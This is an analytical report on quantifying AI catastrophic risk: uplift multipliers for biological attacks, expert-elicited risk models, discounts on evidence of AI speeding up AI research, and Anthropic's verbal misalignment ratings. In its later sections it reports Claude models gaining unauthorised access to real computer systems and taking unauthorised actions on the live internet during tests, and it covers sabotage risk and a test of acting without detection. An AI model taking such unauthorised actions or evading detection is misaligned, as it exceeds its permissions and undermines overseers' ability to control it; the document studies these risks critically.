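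An assessor who wanted a cautious figure for novices in a laboratory could use 2.62, the top of the pooled interval. Unlike a multiplier of 3 chosen "to be safe", this figure is derived from trial data, and a larger trial could narrow the interval. The planning trial's multiplier of 2.53 is nearly the same, so planning scores would have been a cautious stand-in for laboratory work, but this is a single comparison between very different tasks.

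The interval also doesn't account for several reasons why the real uplift could be larger. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so people with more practice might gain more from the same AI. Much stronger models have also been released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

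### From a trial ratio to the risk of harm

A trial multiplier is only one ingredient in a risk estimate. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate

risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the harm if it does. An attacker has to get through several stages, so *P* is itself a product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

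Each *p* is the probability of getting through a stage for someone who has got through all the earlier ones.

Suppose there are five stages and an attacker without AI has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at every stage 1.3-fold, to 65%, the overall chance is 0.65⁵, or 11.6%. The overall multiplier is 1.3⁵, or 3.7, although the 1.3-fold increase at each stage would not look alarming by itself.

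Each probability in the product formula is conditional on success at the earlier stages, so the formula doesn't require the stages to be independent. Multiplying the five multipliers of 1.3 does introduce that assumption, because researchers often measure each stage separately, using everyone in the trial. To multiply those results, an assessor has to assume that success at one stage is unrelated to the chance of success at the next, both with AI and without it.

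That can be badly wrong. Suppose instead that half of all attackers are competent and pass every stage, while the other half fail every stage. A separate test of each stage would again show a 50% success rate. If AI makes 65% of attackers competent, each test would again show a 1.3-fold uplift. The overall chance of success would also rise from 50% to 65%, so the overall multiplier would be 1.3 too. The same five stage results can therefore mean an overall uplift of 1.3 or 3.7, depending on whether the same people succeed each time. Researchers can check which case holds by following people through the whole sequence, as Hong and colleagues partly did, but then few people finish and the estimate is imprecise.

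Estimates should also account for stages that AI doesn't help with, because these reduce the absolute increase in risk without changing the overall multiplier. If the five-stage attack also required a sixth stage with a 1% chance of success, with or without AI, the multiplier would still be 3.7, but the attack's overall chance of success would rise only from about 0.03% to 0.12%. Anterola and colleagues expect the hands-on stages of a biological attack to limit risk in this way for now, but warn that better design tools and laboratory automation are weakening those barriers.

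They also describe the opposite error, in which an assessor underestimates *P* by modeling only one of the routes an attacker could take through a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

A trial can't show how AI affects *N*, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt. If AI also led to 1.5 times as many attempts, the illustrative multiplier of 3.7 would become 5.6. (A cautious multiplier for every stage would push it up faster still.)

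The multiplier for society's total risk can also be much smaller than the one in the trial, because some of the risk doesn't come from the people AI helps. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7%, a little over twice as high, when the forecasters imagined that a repeat of the laboratory trial had shown a fivefold uplift, with 25% of people with AI completing the core tasks and 5% of people without it.

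A simple formula is consistent with their answers. If a share *s* of the original risk comes from people whom AI makes *u* times as likely to succeed, total risk rises by a factor of

1 + *s*(*u* − 1)

With *u* = 5 and *s* = 1/3, the factor is 2.3, which matches the rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The same share roughly fits their forecast of 1.3% if half the participants succeeded, for which the formula gives 1.2%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but multiplying the 0.3% by the trial ratio of 5 would have given 1.5%, more than twice their 0.7%.

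Avoiding the ratio can be safer. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead uses a gain in percentage points. He considers cases such as a ten-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen of a given complexity, and estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

### Building the estimate from expert judgements

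No trial data exist for most terms in the formula. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has proposed using structured expert estimates instead. In the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), assessors choose specific attack scenarios, break each into attempts, stages and harm, and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how each term would change with a model of a given ability. A typical question specifies the hardest task on a standard test that the model can solve, and asks how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed at a particular stage.

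Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. For each term, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for every term from these ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats the process many times. This produces a spread of possible risks, whereas a multiplier gives a single number.

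For the illustrative five-stage attack, suppose each stage's multiplier has a median of 1.3 and a 90% chance of lying between about 1.07 and 1.58. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the overall multiplier has a median of 3.7 and a 5% chance of exceeding about 5.8. A cautious assessor can use 5.8 and report that it is the 95th percentile.

A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time effort, which helps explain why a company with a release date might choose a multiplier in a meeting instead. Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They don't model the likelihood that more people will attack when attacks become easier, and they expect the method to understate risks dominated by rare, extreme events. They also warn that if tests fail to draw out what a model can do, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Adding experts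 or simulation runs wouldn't correct that error.

Anterola and colleagues used the same structure to compare the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For cyberattacks, they estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. They describe most of the inputs as their own illustrative "priors", and they have not yet done the expert elicitation or the simulation.

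Their treatment of defence is nevertheless a good example of a conservative assumption that readers can examine. The $68 billion total excludes any benefit from defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues also show that the total would fall to $43 billion if such defences prevented half the harm from low-skill attacks, and to $18 billion if they prevented all of it. All three totals exceed their reference level of $1 billion, so the assumption did not affect their conclusion about public access.

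For biology, they give no estimate of harm because they found the evidence too thin. Instead, they describe a threshold that companies could use once experts have supplied the missing numbers. The threshold would be met when the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift in *P* exceeded a preset limit, such as twofold. The uplift would have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back, since models already help a great deal with the others. The caution comes from using the 90th percentile, and anyone who thinks that too strict or too lax can argue for a different one.

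*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters directly about the final risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, so a multiplier measured on an unprotected model would greatly overstate the risk from a protected one.

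### Are expert estimates any better than a guessed multiplier?

One objection is that all these numbers are still opinions. A simulation can't add information that the experts didn't have, and reporting a 90th percentile may make the result look more scientific than it is. Experts can also share a mistaken picture of how attacks happen, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

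The record so far gives the objection some support. Most of the participants surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reported in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The forecasters later surveyed by Parry and colleagues still gave a median risk of 0.3%, whereas the earlier experts had forecast 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a company that had multiplied its risk estimate by five when o3 passed the test would have been relying on a conditional forecast that a later panel didn't share.

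The forecasters also predicted the results of the laboratory trial poorly. These are their median predictions for the share of people who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments, came closest to the actual success rates. The virologists were furthest off, yet the multiplier implied by their median forecasts was the closest to the trial's. An assessor who asked only for a multiplier would have concluded that the virologists understood the situation best, and would have missed that they expected over four times as many unaided novices to succeed as did.

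When an expert separately estimates the baseline, the uplift at each stage and the number of attempts, a trial can show which estimate was wrong, and the assessor can correct it without changing the others. This is the main reason to prefer separate estimates. In the illustrative five-stage attack, the overall multiplier would fall from 3.7 to 2.9 if a good trial found no uplift at one stage. If the company had chosen 3.7 to be safe, nobody would know how to adjust it for the new result.

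People do revise such estimates when the evidence arrives. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial result, 26 lowered their forecast of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. To test whether an expert would notice errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning for them, and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is weak evidence because there was only one reviewer, but a bare multiplier couldn't be tested this way. Murray and colleagues also propose registering predictions before future uplift trials.

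For cyberattacks, assessors can compare estimates with breach reports and with tests on practice networks. The reply to the objection is weaker in biology. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check the number of attempts, the chance of completing every stage or the resulting harm against past cases. Laboratory trials can test some of the stage estimates, but the number of people who would try remains a judgement however carefully an assessor estimates it, and a company should label it as one.

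## Discounts on evidence that AI speeds up AI research

When companies estimate how much AI already speeds up the development of better AI, they have to decide by what percentage to discount their evidence. Staff surveys and counts of code probably exaggerate the effect, so some discount is reasonable. But a high estimate is the warning sign, so any discount makes a company less likely to act.

### Has Anthropic passed its factor-of-two threshold?

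Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that automated research worries it because very fast progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and could end in catastrophe if the AI systems had dangerous goals of their own. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the doubling threshold in the company's July 2026 policy compares observed or expected progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold also requires that AI, rather than growth in computing or other inputs, plausibly caused the acceleration.

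In its February report, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" and judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to fully automate research. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

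METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it. METR repeated this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of Anthropic's planned changes.

In its August report, Anthropic still put the speed-up below twofold, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the private version, Anthropic qualified its central estimate of just under 2, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an implied speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

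METR was right about the wording. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was more likely too high than too low is also, in effect, a discount of unstated size. Readers of the private report could not tell whether the company's actual best estimate was 1.9, nearly at the threshold, or 1.5, well below it.

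METR's November review found that the risk was low and that a threshold had plausibly been crossed. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a company ought to reach while the risk is still low. By then, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

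### METR's own estimate

METR published a broader study of the speed-up on the same day as its November review. For this study, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

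Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines figures from Brinsa and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

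| Basis | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An assessor who used the interval to set the limits of a discount would therefore make them too narrow.

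The lower figure of 1.4 could justify discounting the main estimate of 1.9, depending on what caused the difference. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. That would give the assessor a data-based reason to cut the 1.9 by up to 26%. METR also suggests another explanation, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In that case, the 1.9 may need no discount.

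The index can also be too low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understated Model 2 because the company had not given it a full range of general skills. If so, discounting the index score would increase the error.

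The threshold's second condition can lead to another discount. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. At a pace of 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. If the policy requires AI to have caused the whole doubling, the total pace must reach 2.25 to meet the threshold. If AI only has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, which is how Cotra reads the policy, no deduction is necessary. Anthropic could settle this by clarifying the policy's wording.

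Outsiders can't settle much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The public is left with the 1.9 figure and METR's word that other evidence supports it.

The estimate has also risen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that two earlier Anthropic system cards put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and about 1.7, and that data from newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

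### The break-even haircut

A short calculation shows whether a haircut matters. If an assessor takes a fraction *h* off an estimate *x*, the result is *x*(1 − *h*). This equals the threshold *T* when

*h* = 1 − *T*/*x*

This value of *h* is the break-even haircut. A smaller haircut leaves the estimate above the threshold and a larger one takes it below.

Suppose the estimated speed-up is 2.4 and the threshold is 2 (the 2.4 and the haircuts are illustrative). The break-even haircut is 1 − 2/2.4, or 17%. Suppose the assessor believes that such measurements overstate the truth by 10% to 30%. A 10% haircut gives 2.16 and a 30% haircut gives 1.68, so the choice of haircut decides whether the result is above the threshold. An assessor who picks 20% because it is in the middle will report 1.92, and readers will conclude that the speed-up is below the threshold, which the evidence can't show.

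| Estimate | Break-even haircut | After a 10% haircut | After a 30% haircut | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5% | 1.89 | 1.47 | Not met |
| 2.4 | 17% | 2.16 | 1.68 | Depends on the haircut |
| 3.0 | 33% | 2.70 | 2.10 | Met |

With these limits, the choice of discount changes the result only for estimates between 2.22 and 2.86. Outside that range, the assessor can stop arguing about the discount. Inside it, the most useful work is to find out how much the measurement overstates the speedup, and the assessor should report the results at both limits until someone has done so.

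A fixed discount also raises the measured speedup needed to reach a threshold. If a company takes 30% off every estimate, it won't report a doubling until it measures a 2.86-fold speedup. This is appropriate if the discount corrects a real bias of that size, but if the discount is a guess, the company has in effect raised the threshold in its own policy by 43% without amending the policy.

It is often better to work with the probability that the speed-up has crossed the threshold. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true speed-up is above 2. Discounting the speed-up estimate by 10% reduces this to about 20%. If, for illustration, missing a real crossing were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the probability is above 10%. Both probabilities are well above that, so the company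 should act whether or not the discount is right.

### How far to discount what staff report

The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports is a trial that METR published in July 2025. METR randomly chose the tasks on which open-source software developers were allowed to use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower (Kwa, 2026).

The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers were using tools from early 2025, and it was uncertain even then. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the data, puts the average slowdown at 10–20% but the probability of a slowdown at only 66–79%, because results varied so much. It is still relevant that people with direct experience of a tool could be wrong about whether it helped them.

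METR's 2026 follow-up had the opposite problem, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. AI Futures Project reports the study's results as speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x and adds that METR considered them too low. Kwa, who works at METR, writes that developers' preference for using AI eventually made a randomised trial impossible. These measurements therefore need an upward correction, and an assessor who habitually discounts every productivity figure would make them less accurate.

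Assessors have had to rely on surveys because there is no usable trial of current tools. Kwa reports that a wide range of engineers and researchers in METR's 2026 survey said AI roughly doubled their output. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in the spring. By October, their average estimate in informal emoji polls was about twelvefold with the best internal model. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

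Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely. Staff who reported it may have been thinking only of the tasks for which they use AI, or of how much code they produce.

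One could try to derive a discount from the 2025 trial, in which developers believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were actually working at about 0.83 times. Correcting their reports takes a discount of about 31%, which would reduce the speed-ups of 4 and 12 in Anthropic's surveys to 2.8 and 8.3. But the trial is also consistent with people overestimating by a fixed amount of about 0.37, whatever their true speed-up, which would reduce the survey figures only to 3.6 and 11.6. One trial can't show which pattern holds. Kwa adds that the developers misjudged their speed partly because they were inexperienced with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff. The 31% discount is based on data about the developers in the trial, but applying it to anyone else would be ad hoc.

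### From more code to faster progress

Even a perfectly accurate survey of productivity would not measure the quantity that the threshold concerns. A researcher who works faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the company's models improve only if the extra work leads to something useful. Estimating that quantity from productivity requires a model of how research works, but a discount is often used instead.

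Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", but does not estimate the size of the overstatement.

Kwa tried to work one out. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, multiplies the two kinds of work together after raising each to a power equal to its share of the time. If code output rises by a factor *M* and the coding share is *β*, research output rises by

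*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is a 65% discount, but readers can see where it came from and replace the 0.5 with their own figure.

The formula makes a particular assumption about how easily coding can replace other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa found that, given the eightfold rise, varying this assumption over a plausible range keeps the answer within about 3% of 2.8. If coding is a poor replacement, researchers will have shifted time from coding to other work, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much. If it is a good replacement, they will have spent more time coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output.

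The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. Researchers also produce code they would not have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, and Kwa thinks some of it adds little.

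The last step converts the speedup of researchers into a speedup of research progress. Kwa cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research is roughly the speed of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing to the power 0.45. This table shows how the eightfold figure changes at each step, with computing held constant.

| Step | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
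| Lines of code | Anthropic's figure | 8 |
| Allow for longer code | 8 ÷ 1.83 | 4.4 |
| Coding is half the job | Square root of 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Research also needs computing | 2.1 to the power 0.55 | 1.5 |

The total discount is about 81%. If the true figure for longer code were at either end of the trial's range, the result would be 1.4 or 1.7, so this correction alone can't bring the speed-up to 2. Kwa's own central estimate is higher, at around 2.5 for researchers, because he thinks wordy or useless code is unlikely to explain so much of the increase. The same formula converts this into about 1.7 for research as a whole. He stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

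Cotra works in the opposite direction, estimating how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows only at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms depends roughly equally on labour and experiments, so if only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's guess, which is very uncertain, is that labour would have to speed up about tenfold.

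That is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls, as Cotra notes. But with the exponent of 0.55, a twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast, and a 3.5-fold gain would double its speed. The two conversions estimate partly different things, since Cotra's allows for discoveries getting harder and for the separate contribution of training compute. Still, a company that discounted a staff survey by a round percentage would unknowingly be choosing between them.

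### How a fixed haircut goes out of date

A simpler formula shows why this matters over time. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* days, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes people four times as fast at 60% of their work, a day's work takes 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 days, and the total speed-up is about 1.8 times. An assessor who reduces the staff's estimate of "four times" by 55% will get the right answer in this example.

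If AI spreads to 80% of the work, the true speed-up rises to 2.5. But staff thinking of the tasks they do with AI will still say "four times", so the assessor who takes off 55% will still report 1.8.

| Share of work that AI speeds up fourfold (illustrative) | True speed-up | Correct haircut | Result with a fixed 55% haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 50% | 1.8 |
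| 80% | 2.5 | 38% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 23% | 1.8 |

The fixed discount slightly overstates the speed-up when AI does little of the work, and understates it by a growing amount as AI does more. The table also shows total speed doubling when AI helps with two-thirds of the work, long before full automation, which supports METR's objection to the February report.

Amdahl's law also has serious limits. It treats research as a fixed list of tasks, done one after another in unchanging proportions, but people do more of whatever becomes easier. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Anthropic's code figures don't fit a fixed list either. If coding was half the work and the mix never changed, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Even if AI-written code is 2.57 times as long as human-written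 code, output still tripled.

When people can rearrange their work, the true speed-up is higher than Amdahl's law gives. With the same illustrative inputs, a fourfold speed-up on 60% of the work, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives 4 to the power 0.6, or 2.3. That is above a threshold of 2, whereas the result from Amdahl's law is below it. Both formulas apply a single speed-up to very different tasks, although AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code that people must check carefully. They also cover only labour, so a company would still have to convert the result into progress, as Kwa and Cotra do.

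Anthropic could test which formula is closer by recording how its researchers spend their time. In the illustrative case, before AI, coding takes up 60% of the day. If the mix of work is fixed, that share should fall to 27% once coding is four times as fast, and the 1.8 would be about right. If the share stays at 60%, the evidence favours 2.3.

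## Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty

To allow for uncertainty, an assessor who rates risk in words such as "very low" can either raise the rating by a step or treat a capability threshold as crossed when tests can't show that the model is below it. Outsiders can see these adjustments more easily than a margin added to a numerical estimate, but it's harder to tell how much caution they add.

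### Anthropic's misalignment rating

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same phrase in February 2026. In April, after building Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low".

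The reason was a run of incidents in cybersecurity tests, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside testing environment was misconfigured. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, in a test that deliberately gave it access. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that 10 of the institute's 122 runs led to 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its own report on 14 August.

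Anthropic wrote in that report that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it was raising the rating because it had become more uncertain. Anthropic had asked Claude to review a draft, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Claude's comment that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company".

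These are the company's ratings for all four of the risks it covers.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

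### How big is one step?

Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so nobody can say how much caution Anthropic added. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An increase of about a fifth, from 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000, would move the rating up a step, and so would a 500-fold increase, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200. Without even these rough limits, a reader can't tell which increase is closer to the one Anthropic intended.

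Other bodies attach numbers to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1%. AI companies would need much smaller probabilities, but the method would be the same.

Anthropic has published figures for one of its four risks, the development of novel biological weapons. As Mowshowitz summarises them, each group that might try has a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. Anthropic's range for the total is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is what ten such groups would produce. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic's rating for this risk also depends on how much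 current models would help, so the range doesn't define "low", but it does show how much uncertainty a one-word rating may have to cover.

The label also doesn't reliably follow the estimate. In April Anthropic believed that misalignment risk had risen, but left the rating at "very low". In August it raised the rating although it thought its arguments still supported the old one. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on one test of acting without detection, and only slightly better or no better on two related measures. The rating stayed at "low". Perhaps the underlying estimate was still "very low", or perhaps it had risen, leaving less of the margin added in August. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic never said how large that margin was.

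It isn't clear that the step affected any decision either. In February, when Anthropic rated three of the four risks "very low", it concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test. It reached the same conclusion in August, when it rated none of them that low.

### Did the argument already require "low"?

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. The last of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument is that the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone causes on purpose, is "low". Anthropic defines the total as the expected catastrophic harm from all misaligned behaviour, so in simplified form

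total risk = natural risk + engineered risk

Neither the natural part nor the engineered part can be negative, so the total is at least as large as the engineered part. If the engineered part is "low", the total is at least "low".

Two of Anthropic's other claims also use the word "low", but they don't cause the same problem. They concern the harm that certain kinds of misalignment would do without safeguards. Anthropic then multiplies that harm by the share the safeguards would fail to stop, so the result can be very low. Anthropic adds engineered misalignment directly to the total, so nothing later in the argument reduces it.

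Anthropic could reply that its rating covers only natural misalignment, since it used the claim about engineered misalignment to justify leaving that risk out of the main analysis. But it would then have left out a "low" risk to concentrate on a "very low" one, which is an odd way to assess the total. A better reply is that Anthropic uses "low" loosely. In February it summarised all four risks as "low", including the three it had just rated "very low", so the word may mean "low or less" in the claim about engineered misalignment. The argument would then hold, but Anthropic would have to concede that readers can't add up its ratings.

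Adding up verbal ratings can also go wrong when every part is "very low". Anthropic considers eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. With the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000, a pathway with a risk of 1 in 50,000 is well inside "very low". Eight separate pathways of that size have a combined risk of about 1 in 6,250, which is "low". (Whether those eight pathways are the right ones is a separate problem.)

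If Mowshowitz is right, the August rating of "low" follows from the argument alone and includes no allowance for uncertainty. Adding one might have raised the rating. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium". He agrees with Anthropic that doubt about the whole argument would justify "low" even if every claim in it supported "very low". So both think the old rating was too reassuring, but they disagree about whether the new one is cautious.

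### Why raising the rating was still reasonable

The main strength of the August adjustment is that Anthropic published both the rating its arguments supported and the rating it chose. Readers who think the extra caution is unnecessary can ignore it. If the company had instead made each of its eight claims slightly more pessimistic, readers would have had to find and reverse eight adjustments of unknown size.

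The incidents also raised a doubt that was hard to express within the argument. Several of Anthropic's claims assume that it would notice if its models were behaving badly, so a failure to notice weakens them all at once. Mowshowitz notes that the company had run tests 141,006 times with unintended internet access and found the three incidents only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic published its report only two weeks after its own disclosure and ten days after the institute's. Raising the overall rating was a quick way to acknowledge the problem before anyone had worked out which claims to change.

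That makes it a sensible temporary measure, but Anthropic didn't say what would end it. In September the company kept the rating at "low" on the grounds that nothing about Mythos 5.1 implied a significant increase in risk. That reasoning treats the raised rating as the new starting point and doesn't address whether the uncertainty behind the August change had shrunk or grown. Anthropic could, for example, have committed to reassessing the rating once it finished reviewing the transcripts.

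The security commentary calls the change a "precautionary bump" and the ratings the least interesting part of the August report. It argues that the accounts of particular failures are more interesting because they are specific enough to disprove. One of those failures led Anthropic to change another rating.

### A rating that changed because of a finding

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered this traffic, so the company corrected that report's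 rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

The new rating is no more precise than the one for misalignment, but the reason for it is much easier to examine. The gap's dates and size are known, and Anthropic could go back and look for harm. A model searched everything the contractors wrote and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

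Anthropic therefore thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. That reasoning is only partly reassuring, because there were about 2,660 exchanges per person on average, so at least some of the contractors had plenty of opportunity for repeated use. The search of the transcripts is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion.

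If the gap itself did little harm, it can't fully explain the higher rating. Anthropic's larger concern was that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. So this revision also includes an allowance for uncertainty, though the company could begin to estimate how large it should be. It knows that one gap went unnoticed for eleven months. If it searched its other systems just as thoroughly and found nothing, it would have a reason to lower the rating again.

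### Treating a threshold as crossed

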